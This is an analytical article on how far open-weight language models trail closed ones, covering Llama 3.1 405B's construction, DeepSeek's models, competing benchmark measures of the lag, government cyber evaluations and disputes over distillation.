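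A developer can also train deliberately on material that resembles a test without copying any questions, which is harder to detect. Microsoft's phi-3-small may be an example. Microsoft trained this 7.4-billion-parameter model with about a hundredth of GPT-4's estimated compute, yet it scores 121.33 on the ECI, half a point below the June version of GPT-4. The training data relied heavily on carefully selected web pages and text written by other models. That may be a very efficient way to train, but it may also produce a model that does better on exam-like questions than on other tasks. If phi-3-small was not close to GPT-4, a similar score for a larger open model is also weaker evidence that it reached GPT-4's level.

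*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. Open models trailed by roughly 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the private ones. Epoch AI acknowledges the same pattern and thinks it plausible that developers of open models work harder to improve their scores on public tests.

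The 16-month lag behind GPT-4 is probably somewhat too short for performance on unfamiliar questions, but there is no good basis for saying by how much. Adding the same four months would bring it to about 20, but the comparison behind that adjustment includes models released after January 2025, and developers may have trained towards tests either less or more in 2024. The private benchmarks may also measure harder or different skills, which would make open models do worse on them even if nobody had trained towards the public ones.

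The choice of tests can matter as much as training towards them. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, on yaroslavvb's personal site, dates open models with a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, DeepSeek-V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, a closed model 9.8 months older. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scored 6 points higher than Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed model to reach DeepSeek-V3's level had come out only three and a half months before it. An index that emphasises the hard tests of 2026 probably separates models from 2023 and 2024 poorly, since all of them fail most of the questions. Tests from GPT-4's own time are better for dating when open models matched it, even though developers have had longer to train for them.

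### Images and everyday use

OpenAI presented GPT-4 as accepting both images and text, while Llama 3.1 405B handles only text. MMLU and HumanEval contain no images, so their scores don't reflect this difference. OpenAI released GPT-4 with image input to the public in September 2023. A year later, Meta released Llama 3.2 90B, an open model that accepts images. Its ECI of 125.74 is close to that of the original GPT-4, but the score is based mostly on text, so it doesn't show whether the model understands images as well as GPT-4 does.

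Text scores may be a poor guide to how well open models handle images. In 2026 open models trailed further on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, which uses photographs, than on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

High scores also don't guarantee that people will prefer a model for their work. Cloutier and colleagues, for example, prefer Anthropic's closed Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, may score higher on their tests. They attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to the software Anthropic has built around its model. Similarly, a company that downloaded Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 got a model with GPT-4's test scores, but had to supply the servers and build the product itself.

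## How Meta built Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B with a detailed paper on how it built the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers most of what OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4, so it helps show what knowledge, if any, open developers had been missing. Grattafiori and colleagues say the gains over Llama 2, released a year earlier, came mainly from better and more varied data and a much larger training run. They changed the architecture very little.

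The table lists the main ingredients and their sources.

| Ingredient | What Meta used | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | dense Transformer, 405 billion parameters | published research |
| Vocabulary | 128,000 tokens | 100,000 from OpenAI's public tokeniser, 28,000 added by Meta |
| Model size | set by a scaling law | published method, fitted to Meta's own experiments |
| Training text | 15.6 trillion tokens | largely the web, with Meta's own filtering |
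| Data mixture | half general knowledge, half mathematics, code and other languages | Meta's own experiments |
| Chips | up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s | purchase |
| Training software | four ways of dividing the work among chips | published methods, modified by Meta |
| Post-training method | fine-tuning and preference training | published research |
| Post-training data | human ratings and model-written examples | annotators and Meta's own models |

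### A dense model

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The rule of thumb for a standard transformer, 12 × layers × width², gives 406 billion parameters. One of the few changes from Llama 2 was a larger vocabulary, which raised the average English token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. The same number of training tokens therefore covers about 24% more text.

The training compute follows from the number of parameters and tokens:

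6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 1.8 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, most of the difference comes from Llama's dense design, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. GPT-4 would use about 280 billion, a ratio of 1.45, while Llama's training text was only 1.2 times as long.

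Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts to make the training run as stable as possible. A run of this size is too expensive to repeat, and a router that learns where to send each token is one more thing that can go wrong. Grattafiori and colleagues also tried more complex architectures in preliminary experiments and found that the benefits didn't justify the complexity. The run was stable, with few sudden jumps in the loss, and they never had to intervene to stop the model from diverging.

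The dense design makes the model expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on each server Meta trained it on (eight chips with 80 gigabytes each). But Meta reached GPT-4's level without GPT-4's reported architecture, so not knowing that architecture can't have been what stopped open developers from matching it. Knowing it might have saved them some compute, if they could also have kept a mixture-of-experts model stable.

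### Choosing the size

Meta set the model's size with the kind of experiment that Hoffmann and colleagues had published for Chinchilla. It chose a series of compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and trained models of several sizes at each, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. For each budget it fitted a parabola to the losses and took the lowest point as the best division between parameters and tokens. It then fitted a formula to these points:

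D* = A × C^α

Meta modeled the best number of training tokens for a compute budget C as A × C^α, with α = 0.53 and A = 0.29. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the fit recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, but the printed constants give only about 10.5 trillion tokens. An exponent of 0.538 comes close to the recommended figure, so Meta probably dropped the third decimal in print. Even a fully disclosed formula can be hard to reuse when a small error in the exponent changes the result this much over a long extrapolation.

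At the published Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, Meta would have trained a model with about 560 billion parameters on about 11 trillion tokens. Meta's own experiments led it to use nearly 39, probably because its data were different. The difference may not have mattered very much, since Meta found that a moderate error in model size has little effect on performance at larger compute budgets.

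Meta also predicted benchmark results before the run, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4, but without access to OpenAI's methods. Meta first related compute to the probability that small models gave the correct answers. It then related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, using the Llama 2 models as well. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the final score.

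### The training text

Meta collected text from sources that ran to the end of 2023 and discarded a lot of it:

- It removed sites with large amounts of personal information or adult content.
- It wrote its own program to extract the text from web pages, taking care to preserve mathematics and code.
- It removed duplicate addresses, then near-duplicate documents, then any line that occurred more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents.
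- It removed documents with excessive repetition or a very unusual mix of tokens.
- It used classifiers to pick out the best of what remained.

Meta used an earlier model, Llama 2, to train some of the classifiers. It prompted Llama 2 with a description of its quality requirements to label a sample of web documents, then trained a much smaller and cheaper model to predict those labels across the whole collection. Meta used similar classifiers to find pages with code and mathematical reasoning, following an approach that DeepSeek had published.

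The final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta chose it by training small models on different mixtures, using scaling laws to predict how a large model would do on each, and testing the best candidate on a larger model. For small specialised collections, Meta used a test that other researchers had published and that needed less compute. It finished training a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new collection, and checked whether the scores improved.

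Missing knowledge could most plausibly have held open developers back in choosing their training data. The techniques for removing duplicates and training classifiers were public, but Meta had to find out for itself which filters helped and how much code to include. It couldn't start from GPT-4's data mixture because the GPT-4 report doesn't give one. But the experiments needed compute and time more than hidden insight, and a company with Meta's resources could do them. Like OpenAI, Meta didn't identify its sources, so another developer can copy the filtering and the proportions but not the dataset.

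Meta also took precautions against inflated test scores. A separate team, with strong incentives to keep test questions out, collected and processed the pre-training data. In one experiment, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on practice questions for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, at the end of pre-training, and its score improved by 24%. The same training made almost no difference to the largest model's score, and Meta left such practice questions out of the high-quality data it used at the end of the real run. But about 8% of the post-training examples were "exam-like", so the model did get some practice with this kind of question.

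### Running 16,384 chips

A model this size doesn't fit on one chip, or even on one server. Meta split individual layers across chips, gave different groups of layers to different chips, cut long documents into segments, and ran many copies of this setup at once, each on different text. These four methods were public, and one comes from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which earlier developers of open models had also used. Meta modified the schedule for passing work between groups of layers and adapted Nvidia's communication software to its own network.

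With 16,384 chips Meta got about 400 trillion useful operations a second from each, or 41% of the peak. At that speed the main run takes

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5.8 million seconds,

or 67 days without interruptions. In total this is about two and a half times as fast as the 25,000 older A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4.

Over 54 days the training job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or configuration changes. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and roughly 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips work in step, so one failure can force the whole job to restart. The rate was about one unexpected stop per chip every six years, so a small laboratory with few chips would rarely have one.

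Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software restarted the job automatically except in three serious cases. It also had to find chips that had slowed down without failing, since a single slow one can hold up thousands of others. Meta had spent years running large data centres and already had its own scheduler and storage system. Most open developers had neither this experience nor the chips. Knowing GPT-4's parameter count would not have given them either, though a frank account of OpenAI's failures might have spared them some trial and error.

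### Post-training

Meta ran its post-training procedure six times, each time with newly collected ratings and examples. Annotators compared pairs of answers, marked how much better one was, and could edit the better answer to improve it. Meta trained a reward model on these ratings. Meta then generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the language model on the answers it kept.

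Finally, Meta used direct preference optimisation, a method that Rafailov and colleagues had published in 2023. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, without the more complicated reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Meta also tried reinforcement learning, but found that direct preference optimisation needed less compute and worked better, especially for following instructions.

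Developers train a model like this on millions of human instructions and ratings, which they can buy. Llama models wrote most of the other examples. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own programs didn't help at first and could make it worse. Meta solved this by running the programs, returning any errors to the model and keeping only the examples that eventually passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Since Grattafiori and colleagues describe using Meta's own models to write this material, Meta apparently had little need to train on GPT-4's answers by 2024.

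### What changed after Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023, four months after GPT-4. The table uses the reported figures for GPT-4, and the chip-hours for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are calculated from the speed or length of the training runs.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 280 billion | about 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 57 million (A100) |
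| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 million (A100) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 26 million (H100) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million (H800) |

GPT-4 is estimated to have used about 26 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and Llama 3.1 405B used 47 times as much. That first gap is large enough to explain why Llama 2 was so much weaker than GPT-4 without supposing that OpenAI had a secret technique.

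In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 70B, which is about the same size as Llama 2 70B, the largest Llama 2 model, and has a very similar architecture, but was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it closed about three quarters of the gap between Llama 2 70B and the original GPT-4. More and better data seem to account for most of this gain, though better post-training probably contributed.

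### When Meta got its chips

Meta bought many of its chips before it knew it would need them for language models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained this in an interview published with the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 (Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*). Meta had been short of chips while trying to catch up with TikTok on short videos. To avoid another shortage, Zuckerberg ordered enough for the video service and other recommendations, then doubled the order. He expected to use the extra chips to train large models of some kind, probably for recommending content. The interviewer suggested 2022 as the date, which Zuckerberg neither confirmed nor corrected.

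Meta seems to have received many H100s in 2023. The Next Platform, a computing news site, calculated that Meta's allocations for 2023 and 2024 together would fill twenty clusters of 24,576 chips. It used an estimate by the research firm Omdia for 2023 and assumed another 350,000 chips for 2024, which implies about 140,000 in 2023. The site acknowledged that it was guessing a lot, and its total is probably too high, since Zuckerberg said Meta expected to have 350,000 H100s in total by the end of 2024. In March 2024, Meta (2024) announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each and said it was using the design to train Llama 3. The largest model was still in training in mid-April.

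Meta already had a large cluster before that. According to Data Center Dynamics, the research cluster it unveiled in 2022 had 16,000 A100s. *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) puts the pre-training of Llama 2 70B at just over 1.72 million A100-hours, which would take 16,000 chips about four and a half days. At the same efficiency, the cluster could have done the computation estimated for GPT-4's training in about four months.

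This is a rough upper limit on what Meta could have done, because the cluster served other projects, may not have had all its chips from the start, and would probably have run less efficiently on a larger model. Meta also trained Llama 2 partly on its production clusters, according to the model card in *Llama 2* (2023). Still, a shortage of chips does not fully explain why Llama 2 was so small.

Zuckerberg's account suggests that Meta's priorities also mattered. Meta created a group to build leading models for its products only after ChatGPT and the new image generators appeared. At first he expected these products to handle mostly social conversations and simple requests. Meta didn't prioritise programming in Llama 2 because it thought few people would ask coding questions in WhatsApp. It later found that training on code improved general reasoning, and that even a customer-service assistant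 needs to reason through several steps. It then decided to aim for general intelligence and increased its investment.

### Why Meta released the weights

Zuckerberg gave Dwarkesh Patel commercial reasons for releasing the weights. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on running models, so it would save billions if outsiders cut the cost by 10%. It had already saved billions by publishing its server designs, because suppliers adopted them and prices fell. He also resented Apple and Google's power to block features in Meta's phone apps, and did not want a few companies with closed models to have the same power over what Meta could build. He thought Meta would give away little by releasing Llama, since competing models existed and its own products would remain distinctive.

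Zuckerberg also argued on safety grounds that one institution having much more powerful AI than everyone else could be as dangerous as making it widely available. He compared widely available AI to open-source software, where many people find weaknesses and everyone can install the fixes. Patel objected that anyone can train the safeguards out of a downloaded model, and asked how this approach would help against someone making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to remove the safeguards, and conceded that biological weapons might not fit his comparison.

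In an earlier Facebook post defending the release of Llama 2, Zuckerberg wrote that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). But he never promised to release everything. He told Patel that Meta would keep a model closed if it gained a capability the company could not make safe, and that he would release a model costing $10 billion only "as long as it's helping us". The licence already required the largest companies to negotiate with Meta, so that Meta could share the revenue if they resold access to Llama. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.

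The economic reasons explain more convincingly why Meta acted when it did, because they depend on Meta selling products other than the model. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4 and would have lost much more by giving it away. Whatever a technical report disclosed, open developers would therefore still have needed a sponsor that could afford the chips and had a reason to give the model away.

### DeepSeek-V3

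DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B, and used the kind of design Meta had avoided. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4 and less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, about two points above GPT-4 and almost the same as Llama.

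A mixture-of-experts model can fail if the router sends most tokens to a few experts and the others learn very little. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method. For each token, the router picks the experts with the highest values of

sᵢ + bᵢ

where sᵢ measures how well expert i suits the token and bᵢ is a correction. After each training step, the software lowers bᵢ slightly if the expert received too many tokens and raises it if the expert received too few. The correction affects only which experts the router picks. The weight of each expert's output still depends on sᵢ alone, so there is less interference with what the model learns.

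DeepSeek's training was stable, with no unrecoverable jumps in the loss and no returns to an earlier saved copy. The instability that worried Meta can therefore be avoided in large mixture-of-experts models, though DeepSeek had already tested most of the design on DeepSeek-V2.

DeepSeek pre-trained the model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, which saves memory and can speed up calculations. Even so, the figures imply about 340 trillion useful operations a second per chip, somewhat fewer than Meta achieved. The saving over Llama 3.1 405B therefore came from needing less arithmetic per token.

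At a rental price of $2 an hour, DeepSeek's final training cost $5.6 million. The main Llama run would have cost about $53 million at the same price. DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier research and trial runs, so a newcomer could not have built the model for that amount. DeepSeek also drew on work published after OpenAI trained GPT-4, and it improved the model's reasoning by training it on answers from its own R1 series.

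## How the lag has moved since 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and closed models were clearly ahead again. o1-preview was the first widely available reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of steps before answering. It solved 44.6% of the problems on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

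OpenAI said it had trained o1-preview by reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with both more of this training and more time to think. Its graphs had no numbers on the compute axes. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the algorithm, the training problems and the way it rewarded answers. It also hid the reasoning text and showed users only a summary, naming competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Other developers could train on everything GPT-4 wrote, but not on o1-preview's reasoning, which was the most valuable part of its output.

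### What DeepSeek published about R1

DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with weights that anyone could download and use commercially. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, about the same as the finished version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1.

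The paper that came with R1 explains one way to get o1's results, though not necessarily OpenAI's way. DeepSeek took the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. A simple program checked whether the final result was right or the code passed its tests, and gave each answer a reward, r. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

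Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. Each right answer then gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. DeepSeek published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out.

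This training alone raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. So for R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, trained on about 800,000 more examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The paper also describes two approaches that failed: rewarding individual steps and searching through a tree of partial answers. Companies seldom publish such failures, though knowing about them can save developers who are trying to catch up a lot of time.

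DeepSeek left out the problems used in training, the training code and, at first, the cost. Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the missing data and code. A revised version of the paper appeared in Nature in September 2025 and put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at about $294,000.

Other laboratories also built reasoning models within months of o1-preview. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic built one within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. The rumour may be wrong, but two weeks would be plausible for a company that already had a strong base model and only needed to know that the approach worked.

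### Four months or eight and a half

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), R1 passed o1-preview as soon as it came out, which makes the lag about four months. Cloutier and colleagues found a lag of eight and a half months on a composite of tests they built for this period, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. R1 started 12.1 points behind o1-preview on this composite, and the version DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025 closed the gap.

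They measure the lag from the release of o1-preview but elsewhere call the closed model "o1", so they may have tested the stronger finished version, released in December. ECI scores are consistent with this. In Epoch AI's October 2025 edition, the May version of R1 scored 139.6, close to the finished o1's 140.6 and well above o1-preview's 134.6. If they did test the finished o1, open models matched it less than six months after its release.

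### OpenAI's own open weights

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, a user asked Sam Altman on Reddit whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He answered that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one is a mixture of experts with 117 billion parameters, of which each token uses 5.1 billion. Each of its 36 layers has 128 experts, and each token uses four of them. Most of this could have been worked out from the weights. The model card also states that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which the weights don't show. OpenAI had never given a comparable figure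 for GPT-4.

OpenAI was hardly more open about the training data than it had been in 2023. The model card mentions trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, but gives no exact count, sources or proportions. It says the post-training used techniques similar to those for o3, a closed reasoning model whose training OpenAI had not described in any detail. OpenAI also did not release the training code. Other developers of open models also withhold information about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source.

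OpenAI let users see gpt-oss's full reasoning text, which it had hidden for o1, so other developers can train on it. But the release did not raise the top score among open models. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b an ECI of 140.8 (interval 135.3–148.0). Less than two weeks before, Alibaba had released an open model that scored 145.8. Two days after the gpt-oss release, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.

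### How long individual models stayed ahead

The table shows how long it took for an open model to get a higher ECI than each later closed model, the same measure that gave 16 months for GPT-4. The lags are calculated mainly from Epoch AI's scores of May 2026.

| Closed model | Released | First open model with a higher score | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 |
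| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 6 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, July version | July 2025 | 8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 |

None of the later models stayed ahead for as long as GPT-4, but R1 was unusually fast to catch up, at four months. For o1, o3 and GPT-5, the lag was about half of GPT-4's. Small margins affect these lags too. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), had come within 0.06 points of GPT-5 two weeks before Kimi K2.6 passed it, and the May version of R1 had come within 0.7 points of o1.

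### Why the averages are so much shorter

Epoch AI calculated that open models trailed by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, which it describes as about three months. That period includes GPT-4, so the average looks hard to reconcile with a 16-month lag.

Part of the explanation is that Epoch AI averages the lag over capability scores. It plots the best closed and best open scores over time and measures the horizontal distance between the two lines at each score both have reached. A closed model's lead is therefore weighted by the points the model added, regardless of how long the lead lasted. Closed developers added only 4 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and open developers matched those quickly. Epoch AI rates Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was a month old when the Llama model was released, and puts the gap at zero until OpenAI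 released its first reasoning models in September.

The other reason is Epoch AI's lenient rule for what counts as a match. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months. The rule also puts the lag behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at one month, when Llama 3.1 405B matched it, instead of six, when DeepSeek-V3 passed it.

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the lag depends on the starting point. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights came out. For Llama 3.1 405B he gets 71 days, counted from GPT-4o, because Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-4. Had it scored slightly lower, the same method would have counted from GPT-4 and given 16 months. Both numbers are correct, but 16 months is how long GPT-4 went unmatched by an open model, and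 71 days is how far behind Llama was when it came out.

For 2026, Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This produced the four-month average. Epoch AI describes the lag as slightly larger than the earlier three months, but the change of method could account for some of the increase. The 90% interval around the earlier average, 1.1 to 5.3 months, also includes four. The two averages are therefore poor evidence that the lag grew.

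All of these figures count from release, and they exclude unreleased models. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, it had the model for 114 days before releasing the public version, Fable 5. That is about half as long as OpenAI held GPT-4 before release.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues claimed that open models take half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. They divide the history of language models into an early scaling era, a reasoning era and an agentic era, named for models that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing software. In each era, they argue, one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out what it did and copy it. They use different benchmarks for each era because old ones become so easy that they no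 longer separate the best models.

Their first era starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, not GPT-4. If that era is dated from March 2023, when OpenAI offered the model to developers, the three gaps took about 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months to close. The last figure is the time from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

Three data points are very few for a trend, and the last two depend on debatable choices of which closed model open models had to match. The analysis uses Opus 4.5 as the agentic target because it was judged more reliable in use, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the agentic tests, and open models took six months to pass it. If the targets are instead GPT-5.2 and, for the reasoning era, the finished o1, open models took about six months to catch up in both cases, and the lag did not halve.

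Closed laboratories have also been releasing models faster. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that a new leading closed model came out every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Dividing the closing times by these intervals gives lags of about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Open developers may be catching up in fewer months, but by this measure they are still two or three releases behind.

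Other measurements differ on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the gap was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 came out, and had narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the gap was narrowest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. Those two releases were less than four weeks apart, so whether open models appear to be gaining or falling behind tends to depend on which release the measurement starts from.

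That second comparison sets thresholds on each test, usually every 5 percentage points. It measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open model does, which gives about 110 lags in all. A language model made most of the decisions about which lags to accept, and people overruled some of them. The estimate of 8–10 months for private tests may also be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models on outside companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score.

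### The lag in December 2026

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which reached zero on that date. He did not take the forecast very seriously. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months.

On 3 December 2026 the lag was about three months, according to a measurement Raschka published that day using another Artificial Analysis index, which keeps a common scale over time. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was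 177 days behind.

Raschka also gives the lag at release for R1 (130 days), Kimi K3, from earlier in 2026 (95 days), and Ergo, released on 1 December (175 days). The lag has shrunk with each Chinese model he lists, but this is not true of open models in general, since Ergo's lag was longer.

Another index, Artificial Analysis's main one, has shown a much wider gap since it was rebuilt. On 1 September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader, according to Mozilla. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index so that laboratories cannot train on most of the test. Late in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Newer closed models explain some of the difference, and points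 on the two versions of the index are not comparable. But given the split between public and private benchmarks, one would expect a wider gap on secret questions.

### Computer security and long tasks

Governments closely track how far open models lag in computer security, because the lag is roughly the time defenders have before anyone can download a model that attacks as well as today's best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older.

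AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model in computer security even when new. Open models may be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, although AISI has fewer long tests and treats them as weaker evidence. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the lag in its tests has shrunk.

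CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for computer security at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Barry used a version of the ECI for computer security, so comparing his result with AISI's doesn't show whether the lag changed between June and October.

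Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous of these capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which rivals the leading closed models on important benchmarks. Amodei's estimate could still be right, because a model can be close on general tests and still be well behind at breaking into networks.

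For long tasks more generally, Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, an organisation that measures AI models by the length of task they can complete, in terms of how long it would take a skilled person. Open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length closed models can handle doubled every 5.5 months, so at any one time they manage tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. In the same fit the length for open models doubled every 3.9 months. If that is right, the lag has been shrinking and 4.4 months describes only one moment.

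### The dispute over distillation

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid for competing products. It did not publish the evidence. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing the same with Claude. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

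Alongside the Nature version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek said it had pre-trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text written by other models. It also said that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned something from them indirectly. Copying o1's reasoning is a less likely explanation for R1's success, because OpenAI hid that reasoning. If DeepSeek's paper is accurate, most of the gain on AIME came from rewarding correct answers.

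Anthropic's accusation involves enough text to matter. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens each, those would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

According to Epoch AI, the evidence is patchy but weakly suggests that distillation lets a developer reach similar performance with several times less compute. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most this sixfold reduction.

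Small models distilled from R1 also perform much worse than R1 itself. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A lab trying to catch up therefore still needs a large base model, and probably its own reinforcement learning.

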